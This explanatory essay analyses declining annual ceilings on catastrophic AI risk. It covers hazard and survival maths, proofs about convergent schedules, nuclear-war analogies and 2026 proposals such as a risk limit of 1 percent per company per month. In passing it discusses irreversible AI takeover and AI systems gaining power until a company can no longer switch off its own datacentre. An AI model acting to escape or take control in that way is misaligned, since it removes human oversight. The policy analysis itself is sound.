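# Declining Annual Ceilings on Catastrophic AI Risk That Sum to a Finite Total

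## What is an annual ceiling on catastrophic AI risk, and why should it fall?

An annual risk ceiling is a limit on the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe in a given year. A government, or the leading developers by agreement, would set a number such as 1 percent, and developers would have to keep their combined risk at or below it. The ceiling is a type of risk threshold, a rule that states how much risk is too much. Capability thresholds are more popular. They name an ability, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack, beyond which a system counts as too dangerous. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, and advises companies for now to use them mainly to guide how they set capability thresholds.

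Some industries already have yearly limits on the probability of an accident. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan describe how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects a reactor's operator to show that the chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. These limits do not fall over time. A fleet of 100 reactors, each exactly at the first limit, would have about a 1 percent chance of core damage somewhere in any year, and at least one such accident over a century would be more likely than not. A country can tolerate this risk because it can clean up after an accident, compensate the victims and tighten the rules.

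The AI catastrophes at issue here are human extinction and the permanent loss of human control over the future. Because either can happen only once, the risk in any single year matters less than the total risk over all the years to come. A yearly limit that stays the same does not bound that total, which is why the ceiling should fall over time. No government or AI laboratory is known to have adopted such a ceiling.

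### Hazard and survival

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. For example, few people die at the age of 100, because few live that long, but those who do face a high hazard of dying within the year. Similarly, a hazard rate for AI catastrophe in 2060 describes the danger in a world that has reached 2060 without one.

Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year for 100 years. The world must survive every year to survive the century, so the yearly chances of survival multiply, giving 0.99^100, or 36.6 percent. Dividing the century into 1,200 months, each with a twelfth of the yearly hazard, gives 36.8 percent. As the intervals get shorter, the result approaches e^(−1), where e is about 2.718 and the 1 in the exponent is the sum of the 100 yearly hazards of 0.01.

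The sum in the exponent is the cumulative hazard, written H. The probability of surviving a period is e^(−H), and the probability of catastrophe during it is 1 − e^(−H). When H is small, it nearly equals the probability of catastrophe (an H of 0.01 means a 0.995 percent chance), but the gap widens as H grows. An H of 1 means a 63 percent chance, and an H of 3 means 95 percent. Hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added exactly across years or companies, so it helps to calculate with H and convert to a probability at the end.

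The long-run survival probability is the chance that the catastrophe never happens. It is above zero when the hazards of all future years add up to a finite total.

Hazard can build up in two ways. State hazard accrues for every month that a system of a given capability exists, and step hazard accrues with each advance to a more capable system.

### Why a constant ceiling fails

If the ceiling stayed at 1 percent a year forever and the actual risk equaled it, the chance of catastrophe would reach about 10 percent after a decade, 63 percent after a century and 87 percent after two centuries, and would keep rising toward certainty. With a lower constant ceiling, the chance would rise more slowly but still approach certainty.

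| Constant annual ceiling | Permitted chance of catastrophe after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1 percent | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01 percent | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Dividing the ceiling by ten multiplies the waiting time by ten and changes nothing else.

The table shows the risk a ceiling allows. Actual risk may be well below that, and no one expects a regulator to keep the same ceiling for a thousand years. But a constant ceiling doesn't itself secure the world's survival, which would depend on the actual risk falling by itself or on someone later lowering the limit. A declining ceiling puts the expected decline in writing, so people can examine it and hold developers to it.

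The more serious objection is that the danger may be temporary. For some years, AI systems may grow powerful faster than anyone learns to control them, but then the problem might be solved and the hazard drop to almost nothing. In that case, a constant ceiling would do no lasting harm, since it would bind for only a few years. The need for a falling ceiling depends largely on whether the danger ends or continues at some low level for as long as powerful AI exists.

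Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of cosmic dice with a fixed probability of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do. A ceiling makes sense only if he is right, because there is no point in limiting a risk that nobody can change. He also writes, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), that risks can never reach precisely zero but that the right choices can make them "very small". Even a very small annual risk makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years if it never shrinks, so it has to keep getting smaller.

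As an illustration, not a recommendation, suppose the first-year ceiling is 1 percent and cumulative hazard over all future time is capped at 0.10. The chance that the catastrophe ever happens is then at most 9.5 percent. A constant ceiling of 1 percent would allow hazard to reach that cap in ten years.

### The nearest live proposal: 1 percent per company per month

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit research group that wrote the scenario AI 2027, replied within about a week with options for domestic regulation. One of these options is the closest current proposal to an annual risk ceiling.

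The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, lists four measures from easiest to hardest. The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The second reserves minimum shares of each company's computing power for outside customers (say, 70 percent) and for openly published safety research (say, 25 percent). The third stops companies from using their newest models to automate AI research, perhaps by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The last is a maximum level of risk. The project calls this its best guess at an ideal regime, but warns that it needs the most preparation and may be hard to run competently.

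The government would appoint several independent risk assessors and give each of them the access that an employee of the company would have. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk from the company's operations over a stated future period. The estimates have to be made in advance because a review after an existential catastrophe would be useless. The law would require a weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company, to stay under a limit such as 1 percent per month. A company over the limit could slow down, switch to safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, withdraw a model that has misbehaved, or spend more on monitoring. This flexibility is the project's main reason for preferring a limit on risk to a limit on computing power, which slows careful and careless companies alike.

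The 1 percent comes from a worked example that the project considers very uncertain. Suppose that, at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to go from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that transition at 75 percent. With the risk regime in place, they think the United States could reduce this to around 40 percent and still stay ahead of China. Divided among three frontier companies, that risk averages roughly 1 percent per month each.

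By the formula above, a 40 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Spread over three companies and 18 months, or 54 company-months, that is 0.95 percent per company per month, so the project's figure holds if the transition takes no longer under the regime than at full speed. But the regime is partly meant to lengthen the transition, and a monthly limit with no end date doesn't cap the total risk. If regulation added a year, three companies at 1 percent a month for 30 months would create about a 60 percent chance of catastrophe. Keeping the chance to 40 percent would require a monthly limit of about 0.57 percent per company.

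The 75 percent starting point is contested, though not by much. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). That is a cumulative hazard of 0.69, half the project's 1.39.

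The proposed limit of 1 percent per company per month is very high when converted to a yearly figure for the whole industry. Three companies make 36 company-months a year, so the permitted chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30 percent a year. With six companies it would be about 52 percent, because a limit on each company does not cap the total. Three companies operating at the limit would use up the illustrative lifetime allowance of 10 percent in a little over three months.

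The project is open about how lax this limit is and compares it with aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows an aircraft at most a 1 in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. Spread evenly over the hours of a month, 1 percent is about 14 in a million per hour, some 14,000 times the aviation figure, for an event far worse than a plane crash. The project defends the limit by arguing that even 1 percent might be extremely hard to achieve while AI research is accelerating itself. For instance, a company would need contingency plans for a training run that produced a more capable model than expected, and internal governance strong enough to convince an assessor that it would carry them out.

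The limit also does not decline. The 1 percent is an average, and since the early part of the transition probably carries less risk than the later part, the project would set each company's legal monthly maximum higher than that. This makes sense for a dangerous period of limited length, and the project describes domestic pacing as temporary, good for a year or so before Chinese developers catch up. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* reported that the same group also has a longer plan, an international deal that would stretch the transition over perhaps a decade. If three companies each ran a flat 1 percent risk per month for ten years, the total chance of catastrophe would be 97 percent. The 1 percent figure in the August post is only for the domestic case, and a slower transition would need a much lower one.

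Two of the project's caveats apply to any ceiling, falling or flat. First, it is hard to choose which event to count, because a takeover would probably happen in steps, each giving AI systems a little more power. Late markers, such as a billion deaths, may come long after governments have lost the ability to intervene. Early markers, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own datacentre, are more useful but vaguer and harder to agree on. Second, a limit on near-term risk may give companies too little reason to invest in long-run safety research. A schedule of falling limits, announced years ahead, might partly fix this, because a company that could meet this year's limit would still have to prepare for next year's lower one.

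### Proposals since October 2026

Between October and early December 2026, the debate about slowing AI became much more active and moved away from numerical limits on risk. Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes a law with five principles: risk assessments whenever a company starts to train or internally deploy a new frontier model, mandatory outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors, and a power to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Regulators could stop a model that posed an "unacceptable risk", but the essay does not specify how much risk that is. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay proposes no concrete values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency.

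The AI Futures Project has become less supportive of its own idea, at least for the present. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the project's blog, Westover (2026) argues against requiring companies to persuade auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. In his view, nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would rely on unprincipled judgement and commercial pressure would push them towards approval. Companies could then carry on as before with official endorsement. Westover also objects that such rules cover only deployment, not the theft of algorithms from poorly secured companies. He still wants a science of risk assessment, and until it exists he would restrict AI research in cruder ways, such as requiring a six-month wait before new models can be used for it.

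The project currently favours a limit on computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that auditors verify how each company uses its chips and that work on new capabilities get no more than 15 percent of its computing power. They estimate that this would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by about a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent a takeover. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) distinguishes unconditional measures like this one, which apply whatever the evidence shows, from conditional measures, which bind only when a risk assessment or capability test comes out badly. An annual risk ceiling is conditional, so it depends on a sound risk assessment.

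Other approaches also don't use a numerical measure of risk. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses restrictions on the inputs to AI research and longer delays before release as its two representative scenarios. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports on a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligent AI. None of these measures is law, and Stanton describes US legislation as largely stalled but says this could change once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

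Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small without halting development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making them very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, and so would probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, no single country could meet a ceiling that starts low and drops quickly, however well its regulators draft it.

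Replacing the flat monthly limit with a falling one therefore raises two questions. The first is which schedules of ceilings fall fast enough to keep the total risk finite, and what each would require in its early and late years. The second is whether developers, a single government or a group of governments could meet such a schedule while AI systems keep growing more capable.

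## When does a falling ceiling keep the chance of long-run survival above zero?

A falling ceiling keeps the chance of long-run survival above zero if the ceilings for all future years add up to a finite number. This is a standard result about infinite products, and its proof needs only two inequalities. A schedule whose ceilings have a finite sum is called convergent. In a divergent schedule, the running total eventually exceeds any given number.

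### The proof

Let p₁ be the probability of catastrophe in year 1, p₂ the probability in year 2 given that year 1 passed safely, and so on, with each below 1. The chance of surviving the first N years is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). This product never rises as N grows, because no factor exceeds 1, and it cannot drop below zero. It therefore converges to a limit, which is the long-run survival probability.

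Suppose first that the yearly probabilities have no finite sum. For any p, 1 − p is at most e^(−p), because the curve e^(−p) touches the line 1 − p at p = 0 and lies above it everywhere else. Multiplying these inequalities for years 1 to N shows that the chance of surviving N years is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + p_N)). As N increases, the sum grows without limit, so this bound shrinks to zero and catastrophe is certain.

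Now suppose the sum is finite. For two years with catastrophe probabilities a and b, the chance of surviving both is (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab, which is at least 1 − (a + b). More generally, the chance of surviving any number of years is at least 1 minus the sum of their probabilities. Because the total is finite, the probabilities after some year M add up to less than one half, so the chance of surviving all the years after M is at least one half. The chance of surviving through year M is a product of finitely many factors, each above zero, so it is above zero too. The long-run survival probability is the product of these two chances, so it is also above zero.

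*What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an example from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord supposes that humanity faces a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe this century and that the risk falls by a tenth in each century after that. The risks (1 percent, 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on) add up to 10 percent. By the two inequalities, the chance of surviving forever lies between 90 percent and e^(−0.1), which is 90.48 percent, and Ord's figure is 90.46 percent. He describes the total as a "strict risk budget" for the whole future, which each generation has to use sparingly.

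Whether a schedule converges depends only on its distant years. A schedule that allowed a 50 percent chance of catastrophe every year for ten years and then fell very steeply would converge, but it would allow the chance of survival to drop below 0.1 percent. Convergence is therefore only a minimum condition, and how safe a schedule is depends on the size of its total.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, state the same result for risk that builds up continuously. They write δ for the hazard rate at a given moment, so the cumulative hazard H is the integral of δ (the area under the hazard curve), and the chance of surviving to time t is again e^(−H). The long-run survival probability is above zero exactly when the total area out to infinity is finite. Small yearly probabilities and hazards are nearly equal, so the sum of one is finite exactly when the sum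 of the other is.

### Which probability the ceiling limits

Each yearly probability in the proof is conditional on the world having survived until that year. Without this condition, a finite sum doesn't show that long-run survival is possible. Suppose the hazard stays at 1 percent a year forever. Judged from today, the probability that the catastrophe happens in year 100 is only 0.37 percent, because the world must first get through the 99 years before it. For year 500 it is 0.007 percent. These probabilities fall by 1 percent every year and have a finite sum, but that sum is 1, so the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. A regulator who asked assessors how likely a catastrophe is in each future year would therefore see the estimates fall even though catastrophe was certain. The regulator needs to ask, for example, how likely a catastrophe is in 2100 if none has happened by the end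 of 2099.

Multiplying conditional probabilities does not require the years to be independent. One year's risk may depend heavily on what happened the year before, for example if a near miss led governments to tighten the rules.

Estimates of annual risk can also fall because no catastrophe has happened yet, even when nothing has become safer. Suppose experts think it equally likely that advanced AI carries no risk of catastrophe and that it carries a steady 1 percent a year. Their average estimate starts at 0.5 percent. Each safe year is weak evidence that AI is harmless, so after a century without catastrophe the average falls to 0.27 percent. Over all time, these estimates add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.69, which corresponds to the initial 50 percent chance that AI is harmless. A ceiling meant to force safety work has to fall faster than estimates would fall without that work.

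If the actual conditional probability of catastrophe stays at or below the ceiling every year, whatever has happened before, the long-run survival probability is at least the product of (1 − ceiling) over all years. A schedule of ceilings with a finite sum therefore guarantees some chance of permanent survival, provided developers obey it and assessors measure the risk correctly. A schedule with an infinite sum gives no such guarantee, but the world could still survive if developers stay so far below the ceilings that the actual hazards have a finite sum.

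### Falling is not enough

The yearly probabilities in a convergent schedule must approach zero, but approaching zero is not enough to make a schedule converge. The simplest counterexample is the plain hyperbolic schedule, which sets the ceiling at 1 percent divided by the year number: 1 percent in year 1, 0.5 percent in year 2, 0.33 percent in year 3, and so on. This ceiling falls every year and approaches zero, but the yearly values do not sum to a finite total.

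Its sum is infinite, which can be shown by grouping the years into blocks that double in length. Years 3 and 4 each allow at least a quarter of 1 percent, so together they allow more than 0.5 percent. Years 5 to 8 each allow at least an eighth of 1 percent, so together they also allow more than 0.5 percent. The same is true of years 9 to 16 and of every later block. There are infinitely many blocks, so the total grows without limit and the permitted chance of catastrophe approaches 100 percent.

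It approaches certainty extraordinarily slowly, however.

| Year | Ceiling in that year | Cumulative hazard used | Permitted chance of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.029 | 2.9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.052 | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.075 | 7.2% |
| 12,367 | 0.00008% | 0.100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001% | 0.144 | 13.4% |

After a century, the schedule has used about half of the running example's total allowance of 0.10. It passes that total in year 12,367. The permitted chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent after about 7 × 10²⁹ years, compared with 69 years under a constant ceiling of 1 percent.

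Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a second example, in which safety measures reduce the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + t)² while advancing technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k. The cumulative hazard is finite if k is below 1 and infinite if k is above 1. At k = 1.5 the hazard still falls towards zero, in proportion to 1/√(1 + t), but catastrophe is certain. At this rate of decline, which is much slower than the hyperbolic one, a hazard that started at 1 percent a year would reach a cumulative hazard of 0.10 in about 35 years.

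### The debate over nuclear war

The argument that a small yearly risk must end in disaster became prominent in the debate over nuclear deterrence. *The probability of nuclear war, the philosophy of time* (2009) describes how the economist Kenneth Boulding made this argument in 1972. If nobody can rule out a nuclear war completely, its yearly probability is above zero, so it seems that the war must come eventually.

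The Stanford electrical engineer Martin Hellman put this argument in mathematical form in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985). He described the world as being in one of two states, armed defence or global war. Before nuclear weapons, the world could return from global war to armed defence, as it did in 1918 and 1945. After them, he argued, global war had to count as a state with no return. He concluded that as long as the yearly chance of entering that state stayed above zero, a third world war was "a mathematical certainty".

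Hellman compared deterrence to Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, the player has a 66.5 percent chance of dying within six pulls and a 97.4 percent chance within twenty. In a later essay, *Nuclear War*, he added that a 600-chambered revolver would only delay the outcome, and that halving the 50,000 nuclear weapons of the time would not change it either.

Hellman is right about a constant risk, but the convergence theorem shows that he was wrong to claim in 1985 that it makes no difference if the probability varies over time. Suppose the revolver gets one extra chamber after each pull, so that the chances of death are 1/6, 1/7, 1/8 and so on. The chance of surviving n pulls is then 5/(5 + n), which goes to zero. If the number of chambers instead doubles after each pull, the chances are 1/6, 1/12, 1/24 and so on. These add up to one third, and a player who keeps pulling the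 trigger forever has about a 70 percent chance of never dying.

Hellman's own way out of the game also depends on a finite total. He added a third state, beyond war, that the world could enter but never leave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year an armed world has a 1 percent chance of global war and a 2 percent chance of moving permanently beyond war. The chance that war ever happens is then one third, even though the risk in each armed year stays at 1 percent. Averaged over the possibilities that the world is still armed or already beyond war, the yearly risk falls because the world is increasingly likely to have moved beyond war.

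*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) models declining risk with a starting probability and an annual reduction factor. If the factor is constant, the probability that war ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting probability. If there is no reduction, or if the percentage reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate, the probability goes to 1. The paper focuses more on the reduction factor than on the starting probability, which makes sense because, without any reduction, the probability goes to 1 from any starting point above zero.

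The result is less obvious when the reductions shrink. Suppose risk starts at 1 percent and falls by 10 percent in the first year, 9 percent in the second, 8.1 percent in the third, and so on. The cuts continue forever, but their sum is finite, so by the same theorem the risk never drops below a fixed fraction of its starting level. It levels off at about 0.36 percent a year, so Hellman's argument for a constant risk applies.

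Hellman later stated his assumption about time more carefully in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter written about 2021. He puts the risk of deterrence failing at around 1 percent a year, to within a factor of ten. At 1 percent, a child born today would be more likely than not to see a nuclear war. He acknowledges that his model holds the risk constant because nobody can predict when the dangerous periods will come. He also thinks the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably held more than 10 percent of all the risk since 1955. If AI risk is this uneven, a falling ceiling would have to hold in the worst month of a bad year as well as on average, since one crisis could use up the allowance of many quiet years.

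Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, cites only half of a result by Avenhaus and colleagues, that any event with a non-zero probability over a finite period is all but inevitable, given long enough. His conclusion mostly holds under the full result, because he is describing a world that makes no major change to how it handles nuclear weapons, and he gives no reason to expect the risk to decline steadily.

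### Is forever the right test?

A reasonable critic could say that none of this matters for policy. The political scientist Joseph Nye made that point about nuclear war in 1986, in a passage that Rendall quotes. He said that over eight thousand years humanity may have other things to worry about and will probably have colonies in space. The hyperbolic schedule strengthens his point, because its sum does not converge, yet it allows only about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in its first century. A very slight change, dividing 1 percent by the year number raised to the power 1.1, makes the sum converge to about 0.106. In year 100, the two ceilings are 0.01 percent and 0.006 percent. No government would choose between them based on what happens after year 12,000.

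The future may also be finite. *What is existential security* considers a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year in a universe that supports life for another trillion years. The total risk would be about 1 percent, so a divergent schedule could be acceptable if its annual risk were low enough. Natural disasters also limit how long humanity can survive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of human extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year, but their survival probability covers only catastrophes that people cause.

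Rendall replies to Nye that the Cold War record does not suggest humanity has anything like eight thousand years. This is a good answer if the yearly risk is about 1 percent, because a constant risk of that size is already intolerable over one lifetime, even without considering an infinite future. The reply does not address a schedule in which the yearly risk falls quickly at first and then levels off at a tiny value.

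A better defence of the infinite horizon is that it shows whether a regime ever reaches a point after which little danger remains. Under a constant 1 percent ceiling, the permitted chance of catastrophe over the next century is 63 percent, however many centuries have passed safely. Under a convergent schedule, the total risk permitted in all remaining years shrinks towards zero. The hyperbolic schedule falls between the two, since each doubling of the elapsed time permits roughly another 0.7 percent chance of catastrophe, however late the doubling comes.

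Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, modelled the expected value of the future under various paths of yearly extinction risk. In its scenarios, that value is finite whenever the risk does not converge to zero, even if the universe lasts forever. The proof fails when the risk decays exponentially to zero, because the world then has a nonzero chance of lasting indefinitely. Under the hyperbolic schedule, with hazards exactly at the ceiling, catastrophe is certain, but the average wait for it is infinite.

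Convergence should not decide between two schedules that look the same for ten thousand years, as the critic says, and the permitted risk over the next few decades or centuries matters more for that choice. But comparing schedules over a short horizon can hide a large difference in later risk. A constant annual ceiling of one third of a percent permits a cumulative hazard of 0.10 over thirty years. A ceiling that starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth every year permits slightly less, about 0.096, so a regulator who looked only at those thirty years would see little difference. Over the following thirty years, the constant ceiling would permit another 0.10, while the falling one would permit about 0.004 over all later years combined.

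## How do geometric, power-law and stepwise schedules with the same total compare?

Two convergent schedules can start at the same ceiling and permit the same total, yet impose very different limits on developers in a given year. The three compared here all start at 1 percent a year and permit a cumulative hazard of 0.10 over all time, so each limits the chance that the catastrophe ever happens to 9.5 percent. In the formulas, t is the number of years since the schedule began, and each formula gives the highest yearly hazard rate permitted at that moment.

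The geometric schedule is 0.01·e^(−t/10), which falls by 9.5 percent every year. The power-law schedule is 0.01/(1 + t/10)², which falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly, reaching a quarter of its starting level after 10 years and a ninth after 20. The stepwise schedule stays at 1 percent for five years, drops to 0.5 percent for the next five, and halves again every five years after that.

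The geometric schedule permits a hazard of 0.10 × (1 − e^(−t/10)) up to time t, and the power-law schedule permits 0.10 × (1 − 1/(1 + t/10)). Both approach 0.10 as t grows. The stepwise schedule permits 0.05 in the first five years, 0.025 in the next five, and half the previous amount in each later five-year period, which also adds up to 0.10.

| | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 25 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
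|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric: ceiling | 1% | 0.37% | 0.082% | 0.0067% | 0.000045% |
| Geometric: share of total unspent | 100% | 37% | 8.2% | 0.67% | 0.0045% |
| Geometric: cut over the next year | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Power-law: ceiling | 1% | 0.25% | 0.082% | 0.028% | 0.0083% |
| Power-law: share of total unspent | 100% | 50% | 29% | 17% | 9.1% |
| Power-law: cut over the next year | 17% | 9.3% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
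| Stepwise: ceiling just after any cut | 1% | 0.25% | 0.031% | 0.00098% | 0.00000095% |
| Stepwise: share of total unspent | 100% | 25% | 3.1% | 0.098% | 0.000095% |
| Stepwise: cut over the next year | none | none | none | none | none |

The power-law ceiling initially falls at a rate of 20 percent a year, but the rate slows, so the ceiling drops 17 percent over the first year. In year 10, it is about a third lower than the geometric ceiling. The two cross just after year 25, at about 0.08 percent. The power-law ceiling is four times as high as the geometric one by year 50 and about 180 times as high by year 100.

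Even so, the power-law schedule has used less of its total than the geometric schedule at every date. By year 10, the permitted chance of catastrophe is 4.9 percent under the power-law schedule, 6.1 percent under the geometric and 7.2 percent under the stepwise. By year 100, it is 8.7 percent under the power-law schedule and 9.5 percent under the other two. After year 100, the power-law schedule still allows roughly a 0.9 percent chance of catastrophe, while the geometric schedule allows about 1 in 220,000.

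The power-law schedule is better for anyone alive during the first century, if developers can meet it. Its steepest cuts come in the first decade, when methods for controlling advanced AI are likely to be least mature. The geometric schedule is easier at the start but requires the same percentage cut every year. In year 100 it still requires a 9.5 percent cut from a ceiling of about 1 in 2.2 million a year, which may be impossible to verify. In the same year, the power-law schedule requires a 1.8 percent cut from about 1 in 12,000.

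### The first ceiling and the total set the pace

Dividing the total by the first-year ceiling gives the number of years the total would last if the ceiling never fell. In the running example, this is 0.10/0.01, or 10 years. The shorter that time, the faster the ceiling has to fall.

For a geometric schedule with one fixed ceiling per year, the rule is exact. If the first ceiling is c and each year's ceiling is lower than the last by a fraction r, the ceilings add up to c/r. Setting this equal to the total T gives r = c/T, so a 1 percent start and a total of 0.10 require a 10 percent cut every year. (The formula with e gives 9.5 percent because its ceiling also falls within each year.)

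| First-year ceiling | Yearly cut if the total is 0.10 | Yearly cut if the total is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
| 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 2% | 20% | 100% (zero after one year) |
| 5% | 50% | impossible |

A schedule that starts at 1 percent and totals 0.10 needs a cut of at least 10 percent in some year, whatever its shape. If no yearly cut were larger than 9 percent, for example, the ceiling would never drop below a geometric schedule with 9 percent cuts, which adds up to 0.111. The geometric schedule, which cuts 10 percent every year, therefore has the smallest maximum cut. Every other shape with the same start and total has smaller cuts in some years and larger ones in others.

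The total also limits how high the ceiling can be in a given year. If the ceiling never rises, every earlier ceiling was at least as high as the one in year n, so n times that year's ceiling cannot exceed the total. With a total of 10 percent, the ceiling can be at most 0.4 percent in year 25 and 0.1 percent in year 100, whatever the schedule's shape.

A ceiling that starts high but has a small total must fall very quickly. The AI Futures Project's example limit of 1 percent per company per month allows three companies a combined hazard of 0.36 a year. If the total were 0.10, a geometric ceiling starting there would have to halve every 2.3 months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) allows a rough comparison, because its economic model of a flat monthly ceiling uses the project's risk judgments. In the model's illustrative scenario, halving the hazard of a given AI system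 takes 2.9 months even if developers put all their computing power into safety research. At that rate, they would fall behind the geometric ceiling even if they stopped making AI more capable.

A regulator who wants a gentle decline must therefore start with a low ceiling or accept a large total. Starting low helps only if developers can meet that ceiling immediately.

### What the exponent does

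The running example's power-law schedule has an exponent of 2. With a general exponent q, the schedule is 0.01/(1 + t/s)^q, where s sets how soon the decline begins to slow. The total is 0.01·s/(q − 1), which is finite only if q is above 1. To keep the total at 0.10, s must equal 10(q − 1) years, so an exponent closer to 1 means a smaller s and a sharper initial drop.

| Exponent | Cut in the first year | Ceiling in year 10 | Ceiling in year 100 | Total unspent after 100 years | Years until half the total is spent |
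|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 53% | 0.072% | 0.0062% | 63% | 1,023 |
| 1.5 | 24% | 0.19% | 0.010% | 22% | 15 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.25% | 0.0083% | 9.1% | 10 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.30% | 0.0046% | 2.8% | 8.3 |
| Geometric | 9.5% | 0.37% | 0.000045% | 0.0045% | 6.9 |

As the exponent q rises, the power-law schedule approaches the geometric one. As q falls towards 1, most of the total moves into the distant future. The share left after t years is (1 + t/s)^(−(q − 1)). At q = 1.1 the outer exponent is only −0.1, so 1 + t/s has to grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to halve the remaining share. With s = 1 year, a tenth of the total would still be left after ten billion years.

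The power-law schedule with an exponent of 1.1 is by far the strictest in the table for people alive now, though it may look lenient because its ceiling falls so slowly after the first few years. It halves the ceiling within a year and permits only a 3.6 percent chance of catastrophe in the first century, compared with 9.5 percent under the geometric schedule. Most of its stated total risk of 9.5 percent would fall on people living thousands of years from now. A regulator who wanted the same protection in the first century could set a total of 0.037 and choose a steeper schedule, which would make the limit easier to understand.

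For a danger that might last centuries, a power-law exponent of about 2 or 3 seems a reasonable compromise. It keeps a few percent of the total for after year 100 without requiring the ceiling to halve in the first year. If the danger is likely to pass within a few decades, there is little reason to save any of the total for later, and the geometric schedule uses the total better.

### What steps add and what they cost

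A stepwise schedule is easier to administer. Developers know the limit for each period and the date of the next one, so they can plan research, hiring and the retirement of older models around them. The regulator can schedule a full inspection before each cut instead of checking compliance with a limit that changes every day. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, also lowered its limits in steps.

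The cost depends on how long each step lasts. If the ceiling starts at c and stays level for D years at a time, the first step uses c·D of the total. For the whole series to add up to T, each cut must remove a fraction c·D/T of the ceiling. In the running example, this is 10 percent for each year between cuts:

- One-year steps require cuts of 10 percent.
- Two-year steps require cuts of 20 percent.
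- Five-year steps require cuts of 50 percent.
- Eight-year steps require cuts of 80 percent.
- A ten-year step uses the whole total, and the ceiling then has to be zero.

Halving the ceiling every five years lowers it by an average of 12.9 percent a year, compared with 9.5 percent under the smooth geometric schedule. The faster decline makes up for the years in which the ceiling does not fall.

The cut also comes all at once. Developers with a combined hazard of 1 percent a year are within the limit on the last day of year 5 and at twice the limit the next day. In Gan's scenario, halving the hazard of a given system takes about eight months if safety research receives its usual 5 percent of computing power, so a developer who had not prepared would have to withdraw systems or break the rule. The eight-month estimate assumes that capability stays constant, so developers who are also building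 stronger systems would need to start earlier.

Between cuts, the stepwise schedule gives developers no reason to reduce their risk further, except to prepare for the next cut. This matters more for AI than for most industries because the most dangerous period could be short. The entire 18-month transition in the AI Futures Project's example could happen before the first cut. Smooth schedules would not help much either, since over 18 months the geometric ceiling falls by only 14 percent and the power-law ceiling by 24 percent. If AI develops that fast, the level of the first ceiling matters much more than the shape of the schedule.

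Shorter steps reduce most of these problems. With quarterly steps, each cut would be 2.5 percent, but inspectors would have to reassess every company four times a year. One compromise would be annual cuts with a full inspection every second or third year.

### A precedent from clinical trials

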